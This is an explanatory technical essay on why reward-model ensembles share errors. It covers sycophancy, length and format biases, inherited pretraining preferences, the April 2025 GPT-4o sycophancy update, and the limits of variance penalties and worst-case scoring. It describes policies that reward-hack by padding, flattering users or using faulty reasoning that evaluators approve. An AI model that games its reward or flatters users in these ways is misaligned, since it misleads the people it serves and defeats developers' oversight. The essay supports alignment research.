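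Three reward models with different architectures and 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters favoured agreement at similar rates. Similar rates alone don't show that the models share an error, because they could be favouring agreement on different prompts. If each model does so on 35% of prompts, all three do so on only about 4% of prompts when their errors are independent, and on 35% when their errors coincide.

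The instructions for the two groups of replies may also have changed more than whether the replies agreed with the user. As Shapira and colleagues point out, supportive replies may have a more encouraging or assertive tone, and the comparison did not control for length. An assertive tone could account for part of the gap, since the other experiment found a penalty for hedging.

Even so, the score gap predicted how selection would affect sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues applied best-of-n to new responses from a different language model. As n increased, the share of sycophantic winners rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the rest.

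The harm from such a gap depends on how often the policy agrees before training. Suppose all agreeing replies to a prompt score higher than correcting ones by the KL coefficient $\beta$, and the scores don't otherwise vary. Optimal training then multiplies the odds of agreement by $e$, about 2.7. A policy that agreed half the time would agree 73% of the time, whereas one that agreed 2% of the time would reach only 5%. The same shared error can therefore do much more damage where the policy is uncertain about the facts.

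Bharadwaj and colleagues found that four reward models, on average, favoured the more flattering of two versions of a reply about as often as people did. But the models disagreed with the majority of the human judges in 40.6% of cases, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. Three commercial language models acting as judges were more clearly biased, preferring the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

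### Writing style and format

Reward models may also favour responses that sound like a particular language model. Fein and colleagues measured this using 4,800 responses from 24 language models. For each of ten language models, they calculated the probability it assigned to a response relative to the median of the other nine, and correlated the result with the reward.

All five reward models gave higher scores to text to which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct assigned unusually high probability, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. For other language models, the direction of the correlation varied across reward models. Unusually high probability under Llama-2-7b-chat, for example, had a correlation of +0.16 with DeBERTa's scores and −0.21 with Skywork-Llama-8B's. The effects were weak, averaging about 0.1 in size, and the test did not control for quality. If Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct assigns relatively high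 probability to good answers, a reward model that scores quality correctly would also favor the text it finds probable.

The reward models' scores did not simply follow the probabilities of the models they started from. Skywork-Qwen-8B started from Qwen3-8B, but its scores correlated less with that model's relative probabilities (0.06) than with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (0.17).

Human judgments help to separate an error from a reasonable preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time and asked people to compare the versions. They tested four reward models trained on the same dataset, two starting from Gemma models and two from Llama models. On average, the reward models preferred the version with a list or similar structure in 89.5% of cases. People preferred it about as often, and disagreed with the models in only about 15% of cases, so the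 high rate is not by itself evidence of an error. The rate also doesn't measure the size of the effect, because if two versions differ only in format, even a tiny bonus for lists decides every comparison.

Jargon and vagueness were more serious problems, with the models' preferences differing from the human majority's in more than half of the cases. Bharadwaj and colleagues averaged the results over the four models, so we can't tell how much the models differed.

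### Raters' tastes and accidents of the dataset

Reward models trained on the same preference labels can all learn the raters' tastes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may value a supportive tone, or may share the user's false belief and mistake agreement for accuracy. They conjecture, but have not tested, that the second effect is strongest when users rate answers to their own prompts, as in ordinary user feedback.

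Reward models can turn a small imbalance in their training labels into a consistent preference. In 2,500 examples from the training data for the four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied, structured responses beat unstructured ones in 65.5% of comparisons, and responses with jargon beat plainer ones in 54.4%. The responses with jargon may have won because they were better in other ways. In the controlled comparisons, people liked added jargon less than the models did. Across the five features, the average correlation with preference was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

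Some patterns have nothing to do with what raters generally want. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained 25 reward models on overlapping parts of the same data, so that 20 models trained on each preference pair and five did not. For each pair, they calculated the average probability of a correct choice in both groups and subtracted the average for the five from the average for the 20. A large difference means the models had to memorize the pair because nothing else in the data led them to the right choice.

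In PRISM, a dataset with responses from 21 language models, the model that wrote a response was a good predictor of memorization. The reward models had learned to recognize the styles of generally popular models, and they did much worse on unseen pairs in which a rater had preferred a response from an unpopular one. The organizers of a second dataset, COMMUNITY, had recruited an extra group of participants to include more users with less formal education. The reward models had trouble predicting this group's choices unless they had been trained on those choices, although Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in the participants' English or topics.

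On unseen pairs, the models fell back on simple rules, tending to favour longer responses and those that complied with the request. In PRISM, they often had to memorize the cases in which a rater chose a refusal or a very short answer, sometimes a single word. The newer models in the mathematics test, which were trained on data curated to counter a preference for length, did not reward longer responses.

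All 25 models started from the same language model and learned from most of the same pairs, so an ensemble of them would probably share these tendencies. But a model trained on PRISM could not have learned an effect of recruitment in COMMUNITY, and would disagree with them there. The associations the study found between features and memorization do not prove that any feature caused memorization. Each estimate of performance on an unseen pair is noisy because it comes from only five models.

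### What the starting model contributes

Reward models can also inherit errors from the language models they are built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten reward models based on two open model families, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and used the reward models to score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about love and relationships. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing.

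These ten models were trained on various datasets, so Christian and colleagues trained new ones from Llama and Gemma with the same preference pairs and settings. The difference between the Llama and Gemma models was largest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. It was already visible in the probabilities that the original language models assigned to the words, before any preference training.

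The gap between the Llama and Gemma models shrank with more data and was small at about 100,000 preference pairs or more. However, it remained large for reward models based on Qwen and for two published reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, trained on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Their developers used a method designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities, which may explain why the gap between those two remained.

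An ensemble of Llama-based models would therefore share the preference for freedom, whereas one that combined the two families would disagree about it.

It is less clear whether either preference is an error. The question about the greatest thing has no correct answer, and the preference data may not settle it. The experiment shows that part of the score depends on something other than the labels. It tested mainly one-word answers, so the size of the effect in longer responses is uncertain.

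The three Skywork models in the study by Fein and colleagues share a training procedure but have different starting models, so comparing them shows how the starting model affects these errors on ordinary tasks. Their rates of agreement with wrong suggestions ranged from 23.7% to 43.1%, but all three penalized hedging and long solutions. The starting model changed the strength of these errors but did not reverse them.

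### Features that partly track quality

Reward models would share some errors even if their raters were perfect and the models had nothing else in common. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe features such as verbosity and formatting as easily measured proxies for quality that remain when training compresses many aspects of quality into one number. A policy can produce these features more easily than it can improve its reasoning.

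A simple calculation shows why a reward model would use such a feature. Let $q$ be the quality of a response and $\ell$ its length, both scaled to have mean zero and variance one, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. The reward model cannot read quality directly. It sees $s = q + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\tau^2$ and is independent of quality and length. The best linear estimate of $q$ from $s$ and $\ell$ then gives length the weight

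$$w_\ell = \frac{\rho\,\tau^2}{1+\tau^2-\rho^2}$$

If the reward model measures quality without error, $\tau^2$ is zero and so is the weight on length. If $\rho = 0.4$ and $\tau^2 = 1$, the weight is 0.22. Using length makes the model's estimates more accurate on ordinary responses, so training teaches the model to use it. But a policy that learns only to pad its answers by two standard deviations raises its score by 0.43 without improving their quality.

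Reward models that measure quality equally accurately would all learn the same weight on length, even if their noise were independent, so averaging them would not remove the bonus for padding. A model that measures quality more accurately depends less on length. If the noise variance falls to 0.25, the weight falls to 0.09.

Confidence and structure can also be signs of a good answer, since people who know the answer often state it directly and a careful explanation often has clear steps. Verhoeven and colleagues note that others, including Singhal and colleagues, have replaced reward models with simple measures of surface features, often with little loss of performance. This suggests that the features carry useful information, or that the performance tests reward them too.

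### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company thought that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift.

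OpenAI described a change in the balance between reward signals. Suppose the main signal lowers a flattering reply's score by 0.5 and user feedback raises it by 1. With weights of 80% and 20%, flattery lowers the combined score by 0.2. With weights of 60% and 40%, it raises the score by 0.1, and training starts to encourage it. OpenAI did not publish the actual weights or scores, and it did not test how each change separately affected sycophancy in the combined model. It said that every change had looked beneficial on its own.

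The checks before release did not catch the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations had good results but included no specific test for sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. That trial measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had entered the reward. If users rate flattery highly, it will raise both the reward and the trial results, so a good trial result is weak evidence that the training signal was right.

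Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to letting concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

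## What ensembles trained from different random seeds catch and miss

To become a reward model, a language model first learns from ordinary text in pretraining and then learns to score responses in fine-tuning. Repeating the fine-tuning with a new seed takes modest compute, but changing the pretraining seed requires training another language model from scratch. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google compared ensembles whose members differ in pretraining seed with ensembles whose members differ only in fine-tuning seed. Their models are small by the standards of 2026, but Afrin and Shihab build on their findings, as do Monteiro Paes and colleagues.

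### Equal accuracy, different choices

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of T5, Google's language model design, at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Each version had a different seed, which determined its initial weights and which part of C4, a large collection of web text, it was trained on. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every version five times, again with different seeds, producing 25 reward models of each size.

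Two of the three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a conversation, and their reward models learned from human preference pairs. The third was summarizing news articles without contradicting them, and its reward models learned from examples labelled for whether one text supports another.

The 25 models hardly differed in accuracy on held-out data. At 3 billion parameters, their average accuracy was 71.4% on Reddit summaries, 69.2% on conversations and 91.3% on factual consistency, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points. A developer who ran only these tests would have no reason to prefer one model to another.

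They came apart once one of them had to choose. In the next test, a reward model picked the best of 64 candidate summaries and the other models scored its pick:

| Average score of the Reddit summaries | 220M | 770M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Winner, scored by the model that picked it | 1.99 | 2.91 | 2.88 |
| Winner, scored by models with the same pretraining | 1.91 | 2.74 | 2.63 |
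| Winner, scored by models with a different pretraining | 1.71 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

At the largest model size, the reward model that picked the winner scored it 0.53 higher than models from other pretraining runs did. Models with the same pretraining shared 0.28 of this gap, and the remaining 0.25 or so was specific to that model's fine-tuning run. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed would therefore average away the fine-tuning part but keep the pretraining part, which made up between 53% and 73% of the gap, depending on model size. An error common to all 25 models would not appear in any of these gaps.

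Researchers call this underspecification. The training data allow several solutions that work equally well on familiar examples, and the seed determines which one a model learns. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the shared 0.28 to the common starting point. Fine-tuned copies of one language model begin with the same internal representation of text. If that representation hardly separates a fluent summary from an accurate one, each copy that learns to reward accuracy will also partly reward fluency, and will overrate the fluent but inaccurate summaries that the others pick.

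Two reward models of the largest size chose the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases if they shared a pretraining run and in 26% if they did not, compared with under 2% by chance. During reinforcement learning, the models' rankings of the policy's responses grew less alike, most of all when the KL penalty was weak and the pretraining differed. So disagreement rises as a policy moves away from the training data, and an ensemble can use that disagreement.

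The result also affects how developers check for reward hacking. Yuntao Bai and colleagues checked for it in 2022 by training two reward models on separate parts of their preference data, optimizing a policy against one, and scoring the policy with the other. Both reward models came from language models with the same pretraining data, so according to Eisenstein and colleagues the test may have underestimated the reward hacking.

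### What averaging gains

To measure the benefit, Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five and used them for best-of-n selection. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the selected response beat one from the starting policy, according to a larger T5 reward model. These are the results when the ensemble takes the mean of its members' scores:

| Reward used for selection | Summaries, 220M | Summaries, 770M | Summaries, 3B | Conversations, 3B |
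|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5% | 79.2% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 70.0% | 81.4% | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 72.1% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 81.6% |

For summaries at the largest size, varying the fine-tuning seed removed about a seventh of the single model's losses, and varying the pretraining seed removed about a third. Combining the scores more cautiously, such as by taking the lowest, made little difference, and the mean was usually the best method or close to it.

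A single larger model can provide some of the same gain. On summaries, an ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models (3.9 billion parameters in total) scored 85.0%, about the same as one 3-billion-parameter model at 85.3%. On conversations, the ensemble did slightly better, with 79.2% against 77.9%.

Reinforcement learning pushes the policy much further than best-of-n does, and it produced larger differences between the kinds of reward. With the 770-million-parameter models on summaries, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the larger model's score from 1.51 to 1.43 for a single reward model and from 1.66 to 1.56 for the ensemble of fine-tuning seeds, but raised it from 1.85 to 2.04 for the ensemble of pretraining seeds. With the smallest models, all three kinds of reward led to overoptimization. Weakening the penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the score by 1.39 points for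 the single model, 0.92 for the fine-tuning ensemble and 0.45 for the pretraining ensemble. At 3 billion parameters, the two ensembles scored almost the same under the weakest penalty (2.36 and 2.37), well above the single model's 1.73.

The larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the models it was used to evaluate, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen these preference pairs. Ensembles still scored better than single models under PaLM 2. Varying the pretraining seed again helped on summaries, but in best-of-n selection on conversations the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly. After reinforcement learning, the PaLM 2 evaluations showed more cases in which win rates fell as the policy moved further from its starting point, because the T5 model had overrated policies trained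 against related reward models.

On the factual-consistency task, ensembles helped only a little, and the choice of seed hardly mattered. Eisenstein and colleagues conjecture that very short summaries were an easy way to get a high score from every reward model for that task.

### Errors that survive averaging

Eisenstein and colleagues then searched the policies' outputs for habits absent from the preference data. They compared policies trained against the 770-million-parameter pretraining ensemble with policies trained against each of its members and found five such habits.

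In the conversation preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained a list. After reinforcement learning, about 50% of responses did, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members used alone. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post, although raters had only slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying. Summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers, so they contained fewer facts that could contradict the source.

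These changes depart far from the preference data, but the experiment did not test whether people thought each one made the responses worse. The lists are the most doubtful fault, because Bharadwaj and colleagues later found that people preferred them about as often as reward models did. The loss of numbers is a clearer fault, since a news summary without its figures gives the reader less information.

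An error can also survive averaging when only some members share it, and the lists may be an example. Eisenstein and colleagues describe all the members as agreeing on these habits, but only three of the five individual policies adopted lists on this scale. The other two reward models may also have favoured lists, while their policies reached high scores in some other way. Or those two models may have been neutral, in which case the mean across all five would still have kept three fifths of the average bonus that the first three gave to lists.

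### Extrapolating in the same direction

The ensemble members disagreed more as training went on, yet most or all of them rewarded the same bad behaviors. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this failure to the policy moving far from the training data. Ensembles give useful estimates of uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad responses, where small differences between members change how a response is classified. Optimization moves the policy's responses away from this boundary and into regions where the members have no data and all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

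Suppose the training summaries have at most 40 words, and longer summaries are better up to that length but not beyond it. Five reward models learn to add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for every ten extra words, at any length. At 50 words their mean score is 1.0 too high, and the standard deviation of their scores is 0.14. At 90 words the mean is 5.0 too high and the standard deviation is 0.71. The disagreement has grown, but the error is still seven times the standard deviation. The models agree closely because they all learned from data in which longer summaries really were better.

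Research on image classifiers had already cast doubt on the idea that ensemble members diverge strongly on unfamiliar inputs. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) notes that demonstrations of this idea tend to use simple, low-dimensional data. In its own test, with networks trained on 200 categories of photographs, disagreement between members identified images from outside the training distribution no better than a single network's uncertainty did.

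### How well disagreement predicts error

The comparison of pretraining seeds tested a conjecture from *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022), which studied ensembles for the same Reddit summaries. All the ensemble members started from the same pretrained model, but each had a new random final layer and trained on its own random half of the preference comparisons.

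The practical aim was active learning, which means choosing which pairs people should label next. From every 16 pairs, the algorithm picked the one on which the members disagreed most, until it had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen pairs. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues had found that the same idea saved labels in about three quarters of their simulated robot tasks and Atari games. Most earlier work on estimating uncertainty had trained networks from scratch, without a shared pretrained model.

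To find the cause, Gleave and Irving set up a case in which they knew the errors exactly. They trained one reward model on all the human comparisons, treated its predictions as the truth, and trained ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions. They then ranked the test pairs by the ensemble's disagreement and by its error. The correlation between the two rankings was lowest with three members (0.25) and highest with 42 (0.36). Even at 0.36, disagreement accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error, so the members often agreed on predictions that were badly wrong.

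Sampling theory suggests that even thousands of members would not make an ensemble's variance a good predictor of error, although Gleave and Irving thought they might, since the correlation between the two rose with ensemble size. A variance estimated from $J$ normally distributed scores has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/(J-1)}$, which is 100% for three members, 22% for 42 and 4% for a thousand. Most of the noise in the estimate was therefore gone by 42 members, but its correlation with error was still weak.

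The true link may be even weaker, because the model used as ground truth was trained on data from the same raters as the ensemble. Gleave and Irving mention an earlier project whose raters, working under time pressure, seem to have preferred summaries that copied sentences from the article. If the Reddit raters had the same habit, both the "true" model and the ensemble would reward copying, and the test would not detect the error. The study also covers only one task, and active learning might help more on others.

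They attributed this to a trade-off. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the model stays close to what it learned in pretraining, but this closeness also keeps the ensemble members alike. They proposed pretraining several language models, which Eisenstein and colleagues later did. That later experiment measured agreement and win rates, however, so it remains unclear how much better disagreement predicts error when the pretraining varies.

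### What later work has confirmed and changed

In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues used simulated labels instead of human ones and reported that ensembles effectively reduce overoptimization. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) repeated this kind of experiment with 12,000 small reward models, whose input is a language model's numerical representation of a response instead of the text itself. It also found significant improvements from averaging ten models. The benefit shrank once fewer than 5% of the labels were wrong, which suggests that much of what averaging removes is instability caused by noisy labels.

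Reward models that share almost all their parameters can still score the same response quite differently. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models share one network, Google's Gemma with 2 billion parameters, and differ only in the final layer that produces the score. The variance of their scores for a single response ranged from 3 to 14. Some of this variance may come from harmless differences in the overall level of the models' scores. *RewardUQ* calls centring the scores around zero a crucial step that developers often overlook.

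Many ensembles now train only small added parts on one shared language model because this takes little compute, but it makes the shared starting point a bigger problem. *RewardUQ* compares four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, two of which are ensembles. One trains several small networks on top of a single frozen language model, and the other trains several adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a common model. Neither ensemble varies the pretraining. Training also includes a penalty that keeps each member near its random initial weights so that the members don't become too similar, which means their disagreement partly reflects the random initialization.

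No method in *RewardUQ* was best in every setting. The size and earlier training of the underlying language model affected the results most, and methods that keep this model frozen did much better when it had already learned to score responses. The comparison used a fixed set of test responses and did not optimize a policy, so it can't show how reliable the estimates are under the kind of optimization that exposed the failures in 2023.

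How much diversity a new pretraining seed provides is less certain. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers ten pretraining seeds at each of five model sizes and finds that, with some exceptions, language models are similar across seeds. This is consistent with the failures that persisted across five pretraining seeds. But the T5 reward models looked alike on familiar data and diverged once a policy was optimized, so stability on standard tests doesn't rule out useful differences elsewhere.

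Other properties seem to belong to a whole family of models rather than to one training run. Christian and colleagues found a contrast between Llama's preference for freedom and Gemma's for love. It appeared in all 21 pairings of language models from the two families, with up to 70 billion parameters, and tended to grow with model size. Pretraining the same design again with another seed would probably not remove such a preference.

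*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) provides the clearest later confirmation of shared failure, using mathematics problems with known answers. It describes training a model on rewards from language models that evaluate its solutions. The reward rose more smoothly with several evaluators than with one. But after an initial improvement, accuracy on GSM8K fell while the combined reward kept rising, because the policy had found patterns of faulty reasoning that most of the evaluators approved. This result extends the 2023 finding beyond reward models that differ only in their seeds to language models acting as judges.

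### What a very large ensemble converges to

Five members is a small ensemble, and one might hope that the remaining errors would disappear with more. The convergence theorem of Monteiro Paes and colleagues justifies this hope only if the average reward model across training runs is correct. Its proof has two steps. Let $R_n$ be the mean of $n$ reward models drawn independently from a distribution of training runs, and let $\bar r$ be the average over the whole distribution. The first step bounds how much the target quality $r^*$ can differ between the optimal policies for these two rewards:

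$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi(R_n)}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi(\bar r)}[r^*]\,\big| \;\le\; C_\beta \cdot \mathrm{sd}(r^*) \cdot \lVert R_n - \bar r \rVert$$

Here $\pi(R_n)$ and $\pi(\bar r)$ are the two optimal policies, $\mathrm{sd}(r^*)$ is the standard deviation of target quality among the reference policy's responses, and the last factor is the typical difference between the two rewards on those responses. The constant $C_\beta$ depends on the KL coefficient $\beta$. The second step is averaging, which shrinks the difference between $R_n$ and $\bar r$, and therefore the bound, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

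Suppose the reference policy pads 10% of its answers, padding adds nothing to their quality, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the bonus for padding varies between seeds with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, a single model with a bonus of 0.3 raises the share of padded answers to 69%. The mean of a hundred models is typically wrong by only 0.03, and a bonus of that size raises the share to 13%. If the mean bonus is instead 0.5, averaging a hundred models typically raises the share to between 92% and 96%. Adding more models narrows this range around 94% but does not bring the share back towards 10%.

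The theorem does not establish how many models are enough. In the worst case, $C_\beta$ is $e^{2M/\beta}/\beta$, where $M$ is the largest absolute score. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, this is about 5 billion, so the bound guarantees nothing for an ensemble of practical size. The proof also requires bounded scores and a policy that is optimal for its reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments on ensembles, because they regarded the effect as well established.

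The theorem also explains the gap between the two kinds of T5 ensemble. If only the fine-tuning seed varies, $\bar r$ is the average over models from one pretraining run, so it contains every quirk of that run. If the pretraining seed varies too, those quirks average out. But all the members still share the C4 pretraining data, the network design and the human labels, so $\bar r$ includes any error that these produce in every member.

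## Whether penalizing disagreement gives false confidence

Averaging several reward models shrinks an error that only one of them makes, such as a bonus for semicolons, but a policy can still exploit what remains. Pessimistic scoring rules are meant to remove the rest by lowering an answer's score when the models disagree about it.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared two pessimistic rules with the plain mean. For $k$ models with scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$, the three rules are

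$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \big(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

The worst-case rule takes the lowest score, so it prevents an inflated score as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer. Suppose each of five models overrates half of all answers. If their errors are independent, all five overrate about 3% of answers (1 in 32). If their errors are identical, all five overrate the same half, and taking the lowest score protects no better than using a single model.

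The variance penalty subtracts the disagreement, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the developer chooses, from the mean score. It uses all the scores, so a model with an unusually low score has less influence than under the worst-case rule.

### The experiment behind the rules

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and had learned from human preferences. It labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions. In one version of the experiment, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate the usual disagreement among human raters.

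Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with the same settings but different fine-tuning seeds. Most of the results come from 44-million-parameter reward models, which the researchers used either to select responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy or to train it.

In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 candidates, all three rules beat the average single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The two pessimistic rules clearly beat the mean only with noisy labels, where selecting by the mean eventually lowered the gold score while selecting by either pessimistic rule did not.

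In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it with almost no loss in performance. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 20 times larger, and performance suffered.

Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement among the reward models during reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean reward, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. They take this as a sign that the policy exploits any reward model that overrates a response, and that the penalty prevents this.

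This is good evidence that pessimistic rules reduce idiosyncratic error, but much weaker evidence that they reduce shared error. Because the gold model was a different network, an error that all five ensemble members inherited from their common starting model could have lowered the gold score. But the flipped labels were random, whereas raters who like flattery or length err in a consistent direction. As in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, any such taste that the gold model learned from its own human data counted as part of the target.

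When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an ensemble of reward models on human labels, pessimistic rules for combining the models' scores did little better than taking the mean, and the resulting policies still learned behaviors that every model in the ensemble rewarded.

### One formula for all three rules

Hahami and colleagues showed in 2026 that the three rules are special cases of one formula. They replace the single score with a probability distribution $p(r)$ over the possible rewards for a response. An ensemble provides a crude version, with equal probability on each model's score. They then imagine an adversary who wants the response to look as bad as possible and may replace $p$ with another distribution $Q$, but pays a price for moving away from $p$:

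$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\, \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) \,\big\}$$

The adversary's best choice shifts probability towards low rewards:

$$Q^*(r) = \frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

For this choice, $\log(Q^*/p)$ equals $-r/\beta - \log Z$, so the price is $-\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[r] - \beta\log Z$. Adding the expected reward cancels the first term and leaves the effective reward:

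$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can barely shift any probability, and the formula approaches the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the adversary can shift probability freely, so it puts all of it on the lowest score and the formula approaches the minimum. If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the result is exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. For other distributions, the variance penalty is an approximation that leaves out skewness and all finer details of the shape.

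For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for the adversary and for the policy's KL penalty, which fixes $\lambda$, so it needs no tuning. They note that the two coefficients need not be equal.

The pessimism comes entirely from the imagined adversary. The same paper also derives a formula without an adversary by taking a Bayesian average over the uncertain reward. This formula, $+\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, raises the score of a response when the models disagree about it. Probability theory alone therefore doesn't require a penalty for disagreement, and a developer who adds one does so as a precaution against reward hacking.

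The paper reports no experiments and names several practical limits. With five models, the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%. When $\beta$ is small, the variance penalty can push a score below the lowest score any model gave, which the exact formula never does. The most important limit is that the formula is only as informative as the distribution $p$.

That last limit is decisive for shared error. The adversary can change the weight of rewards that $p$ considers possible but cannot introduce new ones, because the KL price would be infinite. Suppose each model's score is the true quality $q$, plus the shared error $c$, plus its own error $u$. Both $q$ and $c$ are the same for every model, so they come out of the expectation:

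$$\tilde r = q + c - \beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-u/\beta}\big]$$

The shared error passes through in full for every value of $\beta$. The correction depends only on the idiosyncratic errors.

### When the penalty favours the wrong answer

For example, a sound answer might have a true quality of 1.0 and a padded answer 0.5. Five models score the sound answer 1.0, 1.4, 0.6, 1.2 and 0.8.

Suppose first that only one model rewards padding, and the padded answer's scores are 5.0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5. Its mean is 1.4, which ranks it above the sound answer. Both pessimistic rules correct this mistake. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the variance penalty lowers the padded answer's score to about −0.6 and the sound answer's only to 0.95. Under the minimum, the sound answer scores 0.6 and the padded one 0.4.

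Now suppose that all five models like padding, and the padded answer's scores are 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.05 and 1.95:

| Rule | Sound answer | Padded answer | Lead of the padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 1.05 |
| Exact formula, β = 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.98 | 1.23 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 1.90 | 1.30 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 5 | 0.50 | 1.97 | 1.47 |

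The variances here use a divisor of four, one less than the number of models, following Hahami and colleagues. With a divisor of five, as in Coste and colleagues' formula, the lead is 1.04 instead of 1.05 when $\lambda$ is 0.5.

Every pessimistic rule increases the padded answer's lead over the sound one, because the models disagree more about the sound answer. Raising $\lambda$ widens the lead, so no positive $\lambda$ can reverse the ranking. If a policy starts equally likely to give either answer and trains with a KL coefficient of 1, it ends up padding 73% of the time under the mean, 74% under the variance penalty with $\lambda$ at 0.5, and 79% under the minimum.

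The numbers are invented, so they illustrate what can happen, not how often it happens. Models can share an error and still disagree. But when many training pairs consistently reward a feature, such as length, all the models can learn to reward it similarly. They have more room to differ on a sound but unusual answer.

Even if disagreement grows with the shared error, the penalty may be far too small. In the earlier example, five models add between 0.8 and 1.2 points for every ten words of a summary, although words beyond the fortieth don't make the summary better. At 50 words, the variance of their scores is 0.02, and it grows with the square of the number of words past 40. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the penalized score keeps rising until the summary has 540 words. To stop the rise at 50 words, $\lambda$ would have to be 25, and finding that value requires knowing the error.

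### The premise that uncertainty limits error

The case for penalizing disagreement rests on two assumptions, that disagreement measures the models' uncertainty and that a reward can be badly wrong only where uncertainty is high. If both are true, lowering uncertain rewards keeps the policy away from badly wrong ones.

The claim about measurement is partly true. Disagreement between ensemble members shows how much the result depends on whatever differs between them. In a seed ensemble, only the randomness of training differs. The argument's final step is also reasonable, since Coste and colleagues saw disagreement stay low when they penalized it.

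The assumption about error is the weak premise. Most work on variance penalties leaves it unstated, but *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* puts it into a formula:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\text{proxy reward} - \text{true reward}| \;\le\; f(\sigma_m, \sigma_h)$$

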